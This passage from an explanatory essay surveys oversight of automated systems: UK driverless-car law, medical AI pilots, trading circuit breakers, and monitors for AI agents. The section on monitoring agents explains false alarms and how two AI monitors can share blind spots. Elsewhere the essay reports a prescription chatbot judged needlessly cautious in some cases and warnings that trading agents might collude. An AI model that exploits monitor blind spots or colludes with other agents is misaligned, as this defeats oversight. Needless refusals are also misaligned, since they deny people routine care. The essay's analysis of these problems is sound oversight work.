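$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Developers can improve on this by adding backups, so that one claim can turn out false without anyone getting hurt.

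People can also write a safety case to justify a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, less than two years after BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that BAE had left many hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Almost everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record.

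### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies all five steps to cars. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. The definition therefore excludes direct human control, so safety has to come from something else.

A car first needs type approval, which establishes that it meets technical standards. The government then authorises it if it can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. The Vehicle Certification Agency will carry out both checks, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). If the car can travel without a responsible person inside, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. A driverless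 taxi service also needs a permit, and in London the city's transport authority must consent to it.

The Act sets the standard at "careful and competent human drivers" or better. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles to define the standard in more detail. For example, cars should anticipate hazards, obey traffic law and stay within the limits of their design. Any comparison with human drivers should use sober, attentive and law-abiding people driving in similar places.

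None of the principles contains a number. The government explains that early fleets will be too small to yield statistically significant results, that some local crash records are unreliable, and that crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise. These are good reasons, since measuring a crash rate takes so many miles of driving. Assessors will therefore judge the car's behaviour, much as a driving examiner does, and the government expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe overall as those drivers.

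Certification may be less reliable for software than it is for people. A short driving test works for people because the examiner can assume ordinary human understanding. A learner who checks the mirrors and parks neatly will not drive on with a pedestrian trapped under the car, as a Cruise driverless car did in 2023. Examiners can't assume the same of software, so they will need to test for mistakes that no human candidate would make.

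### Who answers for the driving

Each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company of good repute and sound finances that is responsible for how the car drives. If the car breaks a traffic law or no longer meets the standard, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government can also suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected problem.

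Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives but must stay awake, fit to drive and ready to take over when the car signals that they must. The immunity that the UK Parliament enacted doesn't cover someone who takes over and then drives carelessly.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software.

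The regime depends heavily on what companies tell the regulator, as the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) acknowledge. Existing offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter left gaps, so the Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, punishable by up to five years in prison. A more serious offence applies if the hidden danger kills or badly injures someone. A company accused of withholding or misstating information has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

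Under this arrangement, the criminal law enforces honesty more than safe driving. If a car kills someone because of a fault that nobody concealed, the family can receive compensation and the company can lose its authorisation, but there may be no one to convict of a driving offence. Separate inspectors will investigate serious crashes without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do.

### A regime that is mostly still to come

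Little of this is in operation. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves the safety principles. Lightwood (2026) said in a ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, that the principles would go to Parliament in 2027. The law firm CMS, in its briefing *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the full system in the second half of that year.

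The permit scheme for passenger services opened in May 2026 and allows pilot services with no driver. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that by early September no operator in London had completed even the scheme's first stage. Uber and the British company Wayve started a robotaxi service there that month, but under ordinary minicab rules, with a licensed driver who remains legally responsible for every journey.

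The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's complex road network. The industry body techUK replied that vehicles must be approved against an exacting framework and then monitored continuously. The framework does require this, but no car has yet been approved or monitored under it.

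The last step is easier to see in California. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 over a software problem that could send them into closed freeway construction zones. On 5 November three of its cars drove into such a zone. Within a week the state banned Waymo from its freeways until the company shows it has corrected the deficiencies. Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the United States, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*.

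The regulator acted quickly and let the cars keep driving on city streets, where their record is good. But the recall evidently had not fixed the problem, which is a reason to have someone other than the developer check important fixes before the cars return to the same roads.

### An eye test without a doctor

Medicine has a clearer example of certification. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and without a doctor interpreting the pictures, the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

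Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind the decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The company froze the software before the trial. Ten American clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no known retinopathy, and staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. A specialist centre in Wisconsin graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers checked the software's results against those grades.

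*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test detects, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87%. It cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 90%. Both figures exceeded the targets set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although the 95% interval for sensitivity extended below the target, to about 82%.

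What these figures mean for patients depends on how common the disease is. If it affects 10% of those tested, 1,000 tests would give roughly the following results:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 87 | 94 |
| Software advises a test next year | 13 | 806 |

Over half the referrals would be unnecessary, and 13 people with the disease would not be referred. These error rates would disqualify a missile defence system, but the FDA could accept them here because an unnecessary referral means an extra appointment, and most people whose disease the software missed would have another chance to have it detected a year later.

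The FDA also lets clinics use the software only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The trial compared the software with fixed targets, whereas Cummings wanted proof that a machine outperforms people. A fixed target is easier to test, but somebody has to justify the number. Abràmoff, who founded the company, has said it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance.

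### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's experiment with prescriptions began with much less evidence. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions through an AI chatbot. State officials waived the laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

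The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, finds the existing prescription in a pharmacy database, and asks about side effects and changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case for further attention. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека* notes that the list of 190 medicines includes anticoagulants, which are dangerous for people with ulcers or internal bleeding. After safety complaints, Utah has removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeat.

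Under the terms Politico reported at the launch, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI may act alone in that class. By the rule of three from the previous section, 250 correct renewals would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.2%. A dangerous combination of circumstances that occurs once in 1,000 requests has a 78% chance of not appearing in those 250 cases, so the first phase can catch common mistakes but not rare ones.

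Politico also reported that Doctronic had a malpractice insurance policy that covers the AI. Such a policy makes an injured patient more likely to receive money, but it doesn't settle who would be legally at fault. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) quotes Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, asking who that would be.

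Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, gives the first results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases, it indicated that more information was needed, such as a laboratory test. Doctors considered this caution justified in 69% of those cases and excessive in 31%.

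Out of 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. Acting alone, the AI would have renewed medicine for those 65 patients that a doctor would not have renewed as recommended. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, and automation bias may have hidden others. The IDx-DR trial avoided both problems by comparing the software with an independent diagnosis. Utah has only the opinions of participating doctors on a limited number of cases.

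The choice of assessor is another weakness. Five AI specialists oversee the pilot, and none of them is a doctor, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. The medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and 11 of its members asked the state to halt it, but Utah's AI office refused. The office's head considers the chatbot overcautious, and the office told *Reason* that it was looking into third-party auditors.

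In July Doctronic expected to switch to fully automatic renewals soon. In October doctors were still approving every renewal, which is reassuring given a disagreement rate of 9%. Utah has started a second pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for certain acne treatments based on photographs of the patient's face. Doctors check these prescriptions too, though some checks may eventually happen after the patient has the medicine.

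### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act applies a version of certification to high-risk AI in general. It sets broad duties, such as managing risks and keeping records, and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows their official standards is legally presumed to have met the duties those standards cover.

The standards are late. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, so companies faced complying with rules before the details were settled. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

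Even with the standards in place, developers will do most of the checks themselves. The maker of hiring software, for example, assesses its own product, declares that it conforms and registers it. Outside assessors examine some biometric systems, as well as products like medical devices that already need an independent check. Saparning objects that these assessments consist mainly of documents and happen only occasionally. For most high-risk systems, the Act therefore relies on the developer's own declaration, though authorities can investigate and fine a company whose declaration is false.

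### Vague criteria, paid assessors and slow rules

An assessor can measure a braking distance, but can measure fairness or accountability only after someone chooses a definition. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), Adel, Bilson and colleagues at Britain's national measurement laboratory distinguish technical qualities such as reliability from social ones such as fairness. They discuss measuring uncertainty at length but leave the broader ethical issues aside.

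Britain's draft principles have the same difficulty. Under them, cars should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group of road users. That presumably rules out the outcome in the previous section's imaginary city, where driverless cars saved lives overall but doubled pedestrian deaths. The wording is much less clear about one extra pedestrian death a year in exchange for 60 fewer deaths in cars.

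Defenders of broad wording can point out that British courts have long judged human drivers against the standard of a "competent and careful" driver without defining it numerically. But a court judges one incident after the fact, with both sides arguing about it, while a certifier has to decide in advance about millions of journeys. A regulator could answer this objection by publishing worked examples and, where it can, figures. Neither would satisfy people who object to killing by machine on grounds of dignity.

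Certifiers may also depend on the companies they assess. Saparning notes that developers usually commission their own AI audits, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Even a public regulator can come to rely on the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Faulty flight-control software then contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

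There is good evidence that changing who pays the assessor helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

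Governments could arrange AI assessments in the same way, but rechecking them would be harder. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke in an afternoon, while reviewing a safety case takes months and requires people whom the developers also want to hire.

Speed is the hardest of the three problems to solve. The official review that led to Britain's Act began in 2018, and the first authorisations cannot come before 2027. Utah started its pilot far sooner, but with weaker evidence. Regulators can save some time by writing standards for what a system does rather than how it works, because those standards last longer. They can also approve changes in advance. The FDA lets developers of medical AI submit a plan that describes future updates and how to test them. Developers who keep to the plan do not need to apply again for each update. The EU's Act has a similar provision.

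Such plans work for changes that a developer can foresee, like support for a new camera. They help less when an update gives a system new abilities, or when fixing one fault might introduce another. Fully reassessing every update would delay improvements that prevent injuries, but Waymo's cars drove into a construction zone five months after the recall that was supposed to prevent it. The developer should not be the only one to decide which updates need a fresh check, because that decision greatly affects how safe the system is.

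## Can automatic monitors and cut-offs take over?

California took less than a week to ban Waymo from its freeways, which is fast for a regulator. But in August 2012, a botched software update cost the stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Most of the damage came from 45 minutes of trading, too little time for any outside body to withdraw permission.

An *automatic monitor* is separate software or hardware that watches a running system and blocks, slows or stops it when it crosses a limit. People choose the limit beforehand, as commanders do for a weapon, but the monitor enforces it. Electronic trading is a good source of evidence about monitors because regulators have investigated its failures second by second.

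### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) reconstructs the day and was written by staff at the two federal agencies that regulate futures and shares.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company set the program to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Under a 9% rule, if 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If the volume doubles only because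 the same contracts keep changing hands, it sells 18,000.

By 2:45 p.m. few real buyers were left. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, sales of 1,100 contracts then pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best bid and the best offer widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. The exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price rose by more than 40 points.

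Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling. Trading firms had their own monitors, which stopped their software when prices moved too far for the firms to trust their data. This protected each firm but removed most of the buyers from the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier, some at a penny. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. The market-wide halt didn't trigger because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%.

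The five-second pause is a single case, and prices might have turned without it. People still argue about what caused the crash. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure that day, and he pleaded guilty. But a price limit in the selling program would have slowed its selling regardless of who else was selling.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

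In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

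Knight, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had been subject to the rule for a year when its order router failed. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.
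2. In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. The market opened at 9:30. Customers' orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending out new orders long after it had filled the original ones.
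5. Staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then activated Power Peg as well.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

A very simple monitor could have caught this by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had none. It did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by

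$$\frac{\$6.65\text{ billion}}{2{,}700\text{ seconds}} \approx \$2.5\text{ million per second}$$

and passed the limit within the first second. Even a cut-off at $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that gave no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

The rule did not prevent the failure. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what was missing. The chief executive signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this fell short of certifying compliance. Ten months before the failure, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in the live market, and it had then fixed only the system involved. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first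 that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. A regulator would learn more from timing the cut-off on a copy of the router with a deliberate fault in it than from a signed statement.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Pre-trade checks cover one broker at a time. Two other controls cover the market itself.

| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks | An order breaks a broker's preset limits | The broker's system blocks the order |
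| Price bands | A share's price reaches a set distance from its recent average | No trades outside the band, then a pause of at least five minutes |
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20% | All share trading stops for the day |

Exchanges introduced the price bands after the Flash Crash. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains how they worked in 2015. The bands follow the average price over the last five minutes. For large companies, they were set 5% above and below that average for most of the day, so a share that had averaged $100 could not trade below $95 or above $105. If sellers' best offer stayed at the lower band for more than 15 seconds, trading paused. The bands were twice as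 wide just after the opening and just before the close, though the exchanges changed this for some securities in 2020.

The market-wide halts go back to 1988. Levels 1 and 2 don't apply after 3:25 p.m., when little of the trading day remains.

A 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news, telephone a client and switch off a faulty program. It mainly slows the market down until people can exercise some control, rather than replacing that control. The five-second pause of 2010 was too short for people to act and mostly gave other software time to resume trading.

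### How well the halts have worked

The market-wide trading halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index fell past the 7% threshold one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the mechanism "worked as intended" and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

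The exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body wrote that report about their own rules, with advisers from six large financial firms. They present good evidence that trading stopped and restarted in an orderly way. It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed anyone, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, once by 5 percentage points. That isn't necessarily evidence against the halts, since investors had real reasons to sell and a halt is meant to interrupt panic, not to hold prices up.

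The price bands performed much worse on the morning of 24 August 2015. Prices were already falling before the market opened. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and after five minutes it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Exchange-traded funds that owned those shares were trading even though investors had poor information about what the funds' holdings were worth.

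InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports 1,278 pauses, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products. One fund that invests in low-volatility shares paused at least five times in the first half hour and traded for less than two minutes in between. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest loss of standing orders to buy and sell were five times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, said the bands had worked and blamed flaws in the market's trading rules. It had an interest in defending the funds, but the repeated pauses do suggest that restarting trading needed as much thought as stopping it.

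The market-wide halt, meanwhile, was never triggered, possibly because of bad data. According to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the official index used each share's last price on its home exchange, so shares that had not opened yet still counted at Friday's closing price. The index showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The fund recovered within minutes, and a halt might have made things worse, but the market's most important monitor was still relying partly on prices that were three days old.

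Real news can also trigger pauses. In April 2025, an announcement that tariffs were on hold set off several brief pauses in stock-index futures, according to the data company Databento. A monitor that measures only how fast prices move can't distinguish a malfunction from a change in trade policy.

### AI agents in the market

A check on each firm's orders could miss trouble that AI agents cause through orders that all look reasonable. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Agents that learned by trial and error all withdrew together, even when the fund was sound. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which an agent that lost money by staying avoids staying again and so never learns that it is usually safe. Agents based on large language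 models never withdrew from a sound fund, but they were hard to predict when the fund's condition was middling.

The game is simplified, and real funds have other investors and other defences. But every agent in the game could stay within its own limits while the group emptied the fund, so a monitor on a single agent would detect no breach. This fits an older finding about conventional trading software. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that such software had improved trading in normal conditions, but that some types might make periods of stress worse.

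The Bank of England has become more worried about AI in markets over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was running simulations of "herding" by AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June its deputy governor, Breeden, said it was unrealistic to keep a person in the loop for everything agents do (*Agents of change*, 2026). Computer Weekly reports that she also raised the possibility of market-wide cut-offs for faulty AI models, though firms so far use agents mainly for lower-risk tasks. In November Hall warned that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski,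 *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

These warnings are about what agents could do, and the Bank has not reported a crash that agents caused. The warnings do support having monitors that cover the whole market, because only a regulator or an exchange can detect that a hundred firms are selling for the same reason.

### A simple monitor with a safe fallback

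Engineers in other fields often handle this problem with a general design in which a complex system does the work, a much simpler monitor checks it, and a fallback takes over when the monitor detects danger. The monitor only has to work out whether the fallback would still succeed if the monitor waited a moment longer to trigger it, not whether the complex system is making good decisions. Engineers can test the monitor and the fallback very thoroughly if they keep both simple, even if nobody can fully test the complex system.

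The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014, is a good example. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an immediate emergency climb and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

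A rough calculation gives the latest moment at which it can act. An aircraft flying at speed *v* in a dive at angle *θ*, which pulls up at *n* times the force of gravity, loses a height of about

$$h \approx \frac{v^2}{(n-1)\,g}\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

before it levels out. At 250 metres per second, in a 30-degree dive, with a pull of 5 g, that is about 210 metres. The aircraft is descending at 125 metres per second, so the climb must begin at least 1.7 seconds before it would hit the ground. The real system has to add time for the roll and a margin for error.

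The designers deliberately made it wait almost that long because fighter pilots often fly low and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor, in another aircraft, could only shout over the radio until the system pulled the F-16 up.

This monitor works under unusually favourable conditions. The ground does not move, the aircraft's movements follow well-understood physics, and climbing is nearly always better than crashing.

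### When no fallback is safe

Stopping a trading program is a decent fallback, but it only prevents further losses. After Knight's router stopped, the firm still had to get rid of billions of dollars in unwanted positions. Investors sometimes use their own cut-off, the stop-loss order, which automatically sells a holding once its price falls to a chosen level. One financial adviser had set his clients' orders to sell after a fall of 15%. On 24 August 2015 there were so few buyers that the orders went through at around 30% down, InvestmentNews reported. Most prices had recovered by midday, but the clients' losses were permanent because the orders had already sold their holdings, as he had instructed.

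Stopping some services is harmful in itself. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concerns from members of an expert group that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions such as payments. A bank can keep an older, simpler payment system ready to take over, but it has to pay for that system and keep testing it.

A missile defence under attack has no equivalent. If its monitor blocks a shot at a real missile, the missile gets through, and if it allows a shot at a friendly aircraft, the crew may die. Which mistake is more likely depends on the situation. In Iraq in 2003, where friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles, holding fire on a doubtful radar track would usually have been right. The same rule could be fatal for a ship with 20 missiles coming at it. Checking the software's arithmetic can't show which situation the monitor is in. Someone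 has to set the default, and an enemy can choose to attack when that default is wrong.

Designers can reduce the problem a little by letting the crew destroy an interceptor in flight, so the system can keep checking the target after it fires. That might have saved the Tornado over Kuwait, because the Patriot would probably have reclassified it. This helps only when the interceptor flies long enough for new information to arrive.

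### A thousand false alarms a day

The ground-collision system rarely has to act, and its designers know exactly what it must detect. Harmful actions by AI agents are also rare but much harder to define, so monitoring for them produces many false alarms.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises

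$$10 \times 0.9 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 9 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}009 \text{ alerts}$$

a day. Only 9 of them are real, fewer than one in a hundred, and the monitor still misses one harmful action. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, the company needs 10 or 11 people working full time, who will spend nearly all of it confirming that nothing is wrong. They will probably become careless, given what automation bias does to reviewers with far fewer cases. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about 9 harmless actions in a million.

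The company could let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. It would then stop about 111 harmless actions for every harmful one, which is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than 111 times as much harm as a needless block. Blocking makes sense for refunds, since a delay does very little harm, but it might not for a hospital's order for blood. A company can also set the monitor differently for each kind of action, so that it needs much less evidence to block deleting a database than to block drafting a letter.

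### Monitors with the same blind spots

If the company adds a second monitor with the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's, the company can choose between two useful arrangements.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 |
| Act if both raise an alert | 8.1 | 1 |
| Act if either raises an alert | 9.9 | 2,000 |

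Requiring both monitors to flag an action would cut false alarms from a thousand a day to one, but would miss about one more harmful action a day. If the two monitors always make the same mistakes, the lower two rows become identical to the first, and the second monitor adds no benefit.

Real systems fall somewhere in between, and their failures often overlap more than their builders expect. People who work on the same hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

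Monitors can also fail together because they share data, as the two Patriot batteries and their command centre did in the F/A-18 shootdown. A monitor can also weaken just when the system it watches fails. Knight Capital's screen was slowest in heavy trading, which a runaway router causes.

The danger is greater when one AI model watches another. Two models trained on similar data may misjudge the same unusual action, and two copies of one model very likely will. Such a monitor can still be worth having because it checks each action afresh and may catch a slip, but the company shouldn't multiply the two error rates as if they were independent. A fixed limit, such as a cap on refunds, is a better check on a model than a second model is, because it can't misread a situation in the same way. The limit should use figures from the bank's records, not the agent's own account of what it paid.

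Before it relies on either monitor, a company can measure how often both miss the same harmful action by running 100 known harmful actions through each in a test environment. If each monitor misses 10 and their mistakes are independent, about one action should get past both. If eight get past both, adding the second monitor has reduced the number that get through from 10 to eight.

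## What can records, audits and appeals do afterwards?

If eight harmful actions in every 100 get past both monitors, the company can find them only after they have taken effect. It then has time to work out what the system did. The aim of this later oversight is *accountability*, the duty to explain and justify conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Such oversight takes four main forms.

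| Form | Who acts | What they need to see | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The operator keeps them | What the system sensed and did, and when | Nothing, but the other forms depend on them |
| Incident investigation | Regulators, safety inspectors, prosecutors | Complete records of the incident, and the staff involved | Recalls, suspensions and fines, depending on their powers |
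| Independent audit | An outside firm, which the company usually chooses and pays | Internal documents, staff, samples of decisions | Usually nothing, though a regulator may act on the findings |
| Appeal | The person affected, then the company or an outside body | The decision and the reasons for it | A new decision in that one case |

Investigators can reconstruct an event only if the record includes the raw sensor data and the software version, as well as the system's actions. A log of the software's conclusions isn't enough, because it includes the software's mistakes. For example, a log of the Patriot's classifications would have listed the Tornado over Kuwait as a missile.

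Records also have to last. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a crash, but a pattern of discrimination in hiring may take years to detect.

### The Cruise crash

The Cruise crash mentioned earlier happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The driverless taxi ran over the pedestrian, whom another car had thrown into its path, and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the US Department of Justice. Engadget's *GM’s Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details* gives the speed as about 7 miles per hour. A car moving that fast covers 20 feet in about two seconds, which would give a remote supervisor almost no chance to intervene. Pulling over is normally a driverless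 car's safe fallback, but here it caused severe injuries.

Cruise had to report the crash to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, whose rules required details of what happened before, during and after the impact. The company filed one report within a day and another within ten days. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, neither mentioned the dragging. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month. A law firm that Cruise hired found that executives had played officials a video of the crash over a poor internet connection without pointing out the part that showed the dragging.

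The consequences arrived over the next 13 months:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.
- In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reports.
- The state's utilities commission fined the company $112,500 for giving it incomplete information.
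- In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also had to submit regular reports and meet the regulator every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case, which means they would drop the charge if the company kept to its agreement.

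The fines total about $2.1 million, which is very little compared with the more than $10 billion that the company's owner, General Motors, had spent on it. Losing permission to operate was a far heavier penalty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

The recall shows that investigating software can lead to a single update that changes how a whole fleet behaves, whereas correcting one careless human driver does nothing about the others. But the regulators first needed to know about the dragging, and Cruise held the best evidence of it. They could have acted sooner if the law had required the company to hand over the complete video and sensor data instead of its own description of them.

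### American crash-reporting rules

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect in June 2025. They apply to the manufacturers and operators that the agency names, and cover automated driving and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes while a person supervises.

A company must report a serious crash on a public road if the system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the vehicle collides with a pedestrian or cyclist. Because of the 30-second rule, a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that its software handed control to a person just before impact. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and they report lesser crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably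 exceeds $1,000.

NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that suggest a defect. If one car hits a parked lorry, it might be bad luck, but if six cars with the same software do so, they probably share a fault. The agency said the 2025 changes would reduce the burden on companies and focus reporting on safety-critical crashes. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, objected that companies no longer have to report a crash involving a car with driver assistance merely because a vehicle needed towing. It also complained that the agency had missed a chance to deal with underreporting.

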